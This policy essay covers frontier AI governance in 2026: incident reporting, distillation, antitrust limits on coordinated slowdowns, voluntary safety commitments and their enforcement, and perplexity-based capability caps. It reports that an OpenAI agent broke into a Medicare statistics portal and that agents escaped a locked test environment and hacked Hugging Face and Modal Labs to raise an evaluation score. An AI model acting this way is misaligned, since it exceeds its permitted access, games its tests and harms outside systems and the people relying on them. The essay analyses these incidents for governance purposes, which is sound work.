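Telling competitors about a danger is different from telling the government or the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) defines information sharing as a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge that may prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, generally required by a law or agreement.

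The Forum warned that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, or triggers a duty to report. It therefore wanted precise definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. These concerns are real, but the recommendations would also make compliance easier for the companies that have to report.

An incident the following month shows what depends on these choices. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

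- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it during a retrospective review.
- On 10 September, at least 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- The agency noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it.

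OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

The agreement among the Forum's members could not have fixed this, because sharing was restricted to member companies. Even if OpenAI had told every other member on 12 August, Services Australia would still have known nothing. A duty to report within, say, three days of discovery would have removed most of the wait between August and September. The first notice could have been a few sentences, with the full analysis to follow, which would also address the Forum's objection to rushed reports.

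A reporting duty would not have helped before August, because OpenAI apparently had not yet identified the breach. Finding it sooner would have required better monitoring. The nine days that passed within the Australian government support another of the Forum's points, that a government needs people and procedures to act on the reports it receives. The Forum said in May that it was exploring ways to share information with governments. Even if it does, voluntary briefings would still let the company decide what to tell the government and when.

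### Distillation: safety or commerce?

The members also share information about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* is about outsiders who use it to copy a model's capabilities, often in breach of its terms of use. The safety argument is that the copy may reproduce the original's ability to write code for cyberattacks but not its safeguards.

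In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reported to be sharing information through the Forum about rivals that distil their models. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described this as an effort to protect their commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the think tank FDD, welcomed it as a defence against industrial espionage.

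Cooperation against distillation protects both public safety and developers' revenue, but some cases threaten one much more than the other. If a competitor distils a model and adds excellent safeguards, the original developer loses customers but the public faces little extra danger. If a criminal group distils a model for its own cyberattacks and never sells it, the danger is large but the developer loses little revenue. A forum concerned only with safety would give the criminal group priority. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept some research uses of distillation if the researchers are not trying to build commercial competitors, so the usual distinction between fair and unfair use is at least partly commercial.

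Sharing information about suspected distillation could also harm innocent users. The Forum acknowledges that each common method of adversarial distillation has benign uses. A researcher who collects thousands of answers for a study might look like someone copying a model, and if companies shared their suspicions, one mistaken judgement could cut that researcher off from several leading models at once. The members' agreement limits the use of shared information to safety and security, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies comply.

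### How far antitrust law lets them go

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some kinds, such as fixing prices or jointly restricting output, with little further inquiry. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is much easier to defend than agreeing to release new models more slowly, because it leaves each company free to decide what to sell and when.

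Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to show that the companies agreed to act together, and public statements of support may not be enough to prove that.

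Amodei foresaw the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman thought that safety work did not need to wait for one. If he is right, the law is a weaker excuse for avoiding safety talks than the companies' lawyers may think. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argued that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

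Others distrusted the request itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' bid for an exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want a law and permission to coordinate until there is one. But an exemption would take effect at once, and if the law never came, the companies would have gained the power to restrain competition without accepting any new duty.

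In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for Northlight, whose lawyers mainly need to know which technical details its engineers may send to a competitor. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could include it in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They last issued those guidelines in 2000 and are now updating them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

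## The argument for voluntary commitments ahead of law

Companies can share safety information and still not act on it. Frontier companies say they should also make binding public commitments about their conduct now, because legislatures will take years to catch up. OpenAI made an early and ambitious version of this case in *Governance of superintelligence*, published six days after Altman's first Senate testimony.

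### OpenAI's sequence

OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. It thought such systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would inspect the most powerful projects, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules such an agency might one day impose, and individual countries would then implement them.

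OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain annual rate. A limit of 20%, for example, would require a decision about what to measure, and OpenAI did not propose a measure until 2026.

OpenAI's 2023 plan would have exempted models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. OpenAI compared the risks of the systems available that year to those of other internet technologies, so the plan would have placed few requirements on the products it was then selling. For the most powerful systems, OpenAI wanted strong public oversight and limits decided democratically by people around the world. It admitted it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

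IAEA inspectors work under agreements that states have signed, and the agency can report a state that breaks its agreement to the UN Security Council. Companies that make voluntary commitments, the first step in OpenAI's plan, face no comparable enforcement. The plan therefore depends on countries taking the second step and making the requirements law fairly soon.

### The promises made in Seoul

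A year later, sixteen companies took a version of the first step. Nine of the companies on the UK government's list were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

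The Frontier AI Safety Commitments describe three outcomes:

- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable.
- They hold themselves accountable by assigning roles, responsibilities and resources.
- They are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would state which model capabilities the company considered dangerous and what it would do if a model reached them. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

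Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check its work. The commitments contain no penalty for a breach, and a company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

Suppose Northlight promises not to release any model that raises a novice's success rate in a test of pathogen work by more than 20 percentage points. Its new model raises the rate by 24 points. Northlight reviews the test, decides 30 points is a better threshold, publishes its reasons and releases the model. The reasons might be poor, but it would be hard to find a sentence in the commitments that Northlight had broken.

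According to the UK government, the ministers who met in Seoul aimed to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for the Paris summit. That summit did not adopt any, so the companies' own thresholds remained. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a scientific report for the Seoul summit, had welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

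### How well the companies complied

By the Paris summit, nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework and xAI had published a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen had not met every part of the promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. Ten were original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. Eight of the twenty signatories were therefore still missing from METR's count ten months after the deadline.

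Publishing a framework is also an easy standard to meet. All twelve policies had provisions on accountability and on updates, but only nine covered how often the company would evaluate its models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall was in practices that a competitor had already adopted.

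The frameworks later improved. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, described fuller versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The companies published these versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so the improvement may be partly due to the prospect of law.

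An earlier set of promises went to the White House. Fifteen companies made them in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists averages for five areas:

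| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% |
| Red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 62% |
| Watermarking AI-generated content | 48% |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on securing their model weights. They may still have had good security, because the method credits only public evidence and companies have reason not to describe their defences in detail. The public therefore cannot tell which companies are secretive and which are careless, but inspectors could if they were shown the defences in confidence.

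Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over what one of the Seoul commitments required. Google released the model as "experimental" on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise to report publicly on its models. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. The commitments give no deadline for such reports and do not mention experimental releases, so both sides had an arguable position, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

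### When keeping a promise is expensive

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its safety framework to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026, reasoning that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promising to act alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new version of the framework separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse course.

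Anthropic's reason is serious, and it resembles the earlier example in which a company that shares warnings is put at a disadvantage while a silent one benefits. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. If it was willing to stop only when they did, an accurate promise would have been conditional. Removing the promise is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, which included not developing a model whose risks it could not control and made no exception for competition. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them since February 2026, so a critic has to specify which version the company should have followed.

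OpenAI did pause training after revealing in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access.

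OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is the best evidence that companies will keep safety promises even when doing so hurts their business, since OpenAI gave up a planned product. But the pauses followed failures that OpenAI had not prevented, and it decided for itself when to resume. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also noted a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the hacking began. A reader of both companies' policies in 2025 would probably have expected Anthropic to pause rather than OpenAI, because OpenAI's policy let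 it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Promises that became law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and comply with it.

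The commitments had less influence in the EU. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on the day of the Seoul announcement, having settled its main duties months earlier. The companies' frameworks had more influence on the Code of Practice, under which developers write their own frameworks.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published by the company | Published; the company must follow it | Sent to the Commission's AI Office |
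| Who sets thresholds | The company | The company | The company, subject to the AI Office's review |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't adopt the strongest Seoul promise, so it doesn't itself forbid releasing a model that exceeds a threshold. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic therefore reduced what California could hold it to when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. If Northlight raised its threshold from 20 points to 30 before releasing the model, SB 53 would require the company to explain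 the change honestly but wouldn't stop the release.

Some companies have since asked for more legislation. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for frontier regulation in writing, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed that Congress write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. These requests support the view that voluntary commitments prepare the way for legislation, since the companies were asking Congress to require what many of them already did.

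### Promises offered in place of law

Governments and companies have also cited voluntary commitments as a reason to delay or limit legislation. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models underlying AI products, without penalties at first, but they did not get their way. At the Seoul summit, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that earlier voluntary agreements had been working and that it was too early to legislate. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had voluntarily signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

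The federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements instead of a statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order built on the companies' promises, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order set up what Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with frontier companies. He had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the order a step in the right direction but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

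On 29 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws or regulations. In Basu's view, it made self-regulation Washington's official response to the incidents. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

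This doesn't prove that promises caused the delay, since Trump was already reluctant to regulate and might have done even less if the companies had offered nothing. The evidence fits the narrower conclusion that a legislature that wants a law can use the promises as a first draft, while a government that doesn't want one can present them as a substitute. Companies influence which happens by what they ask for, and OpenAI's requests in 2025 and 2026 favored different outcomes.

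Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has no longer had to rely on promises from the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information from them, evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and fine the developers. No voluntary forum can force a company to hand over a document. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The law also has limits, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests of this kind.

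### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI returned to its 2023 idea of limiting AI capability, this time with limits measured against human ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people and loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Companies would need evidence of adequate safeguards to pass each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

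The measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the correct tokens in a text of *N* tokens received probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Better models score lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

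Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that one of three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

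Kaplan also thought companies could easily make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He preferred to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research alongside loss.

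A model's perplexity score can change with how it divides text into tokens, even if its predictions are no better or worse. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 divides a text into 100 tokens, and a second model predicts the whole text equally well but divides it into 80. The second model's perplexity is 4^(100/80), or about 5.7, so it wrongly looks weaker. Scoring by character would fix this problem, but the rule has to specify it.

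The exchange supports part of the argument from expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that companies rarely share, and Kaplan could test the proposal against several models at once. But outsiders had found the main weakness before he replied. On 30 November the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. The same day, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested the idea on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that also held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, particularly once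 a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

Ivanov and Mowshowitz needed data and a specific proposal to criticise, but not a seat in the forum where companies would set the limit. Both companies may have chosen their measures in good faith, but each knows far more than the public about how its next model would score. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Whoever chooses the measure makes part of that decision, because a limit on perplexity could block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, while a limit on Anthropic's capability score could do the opposite.
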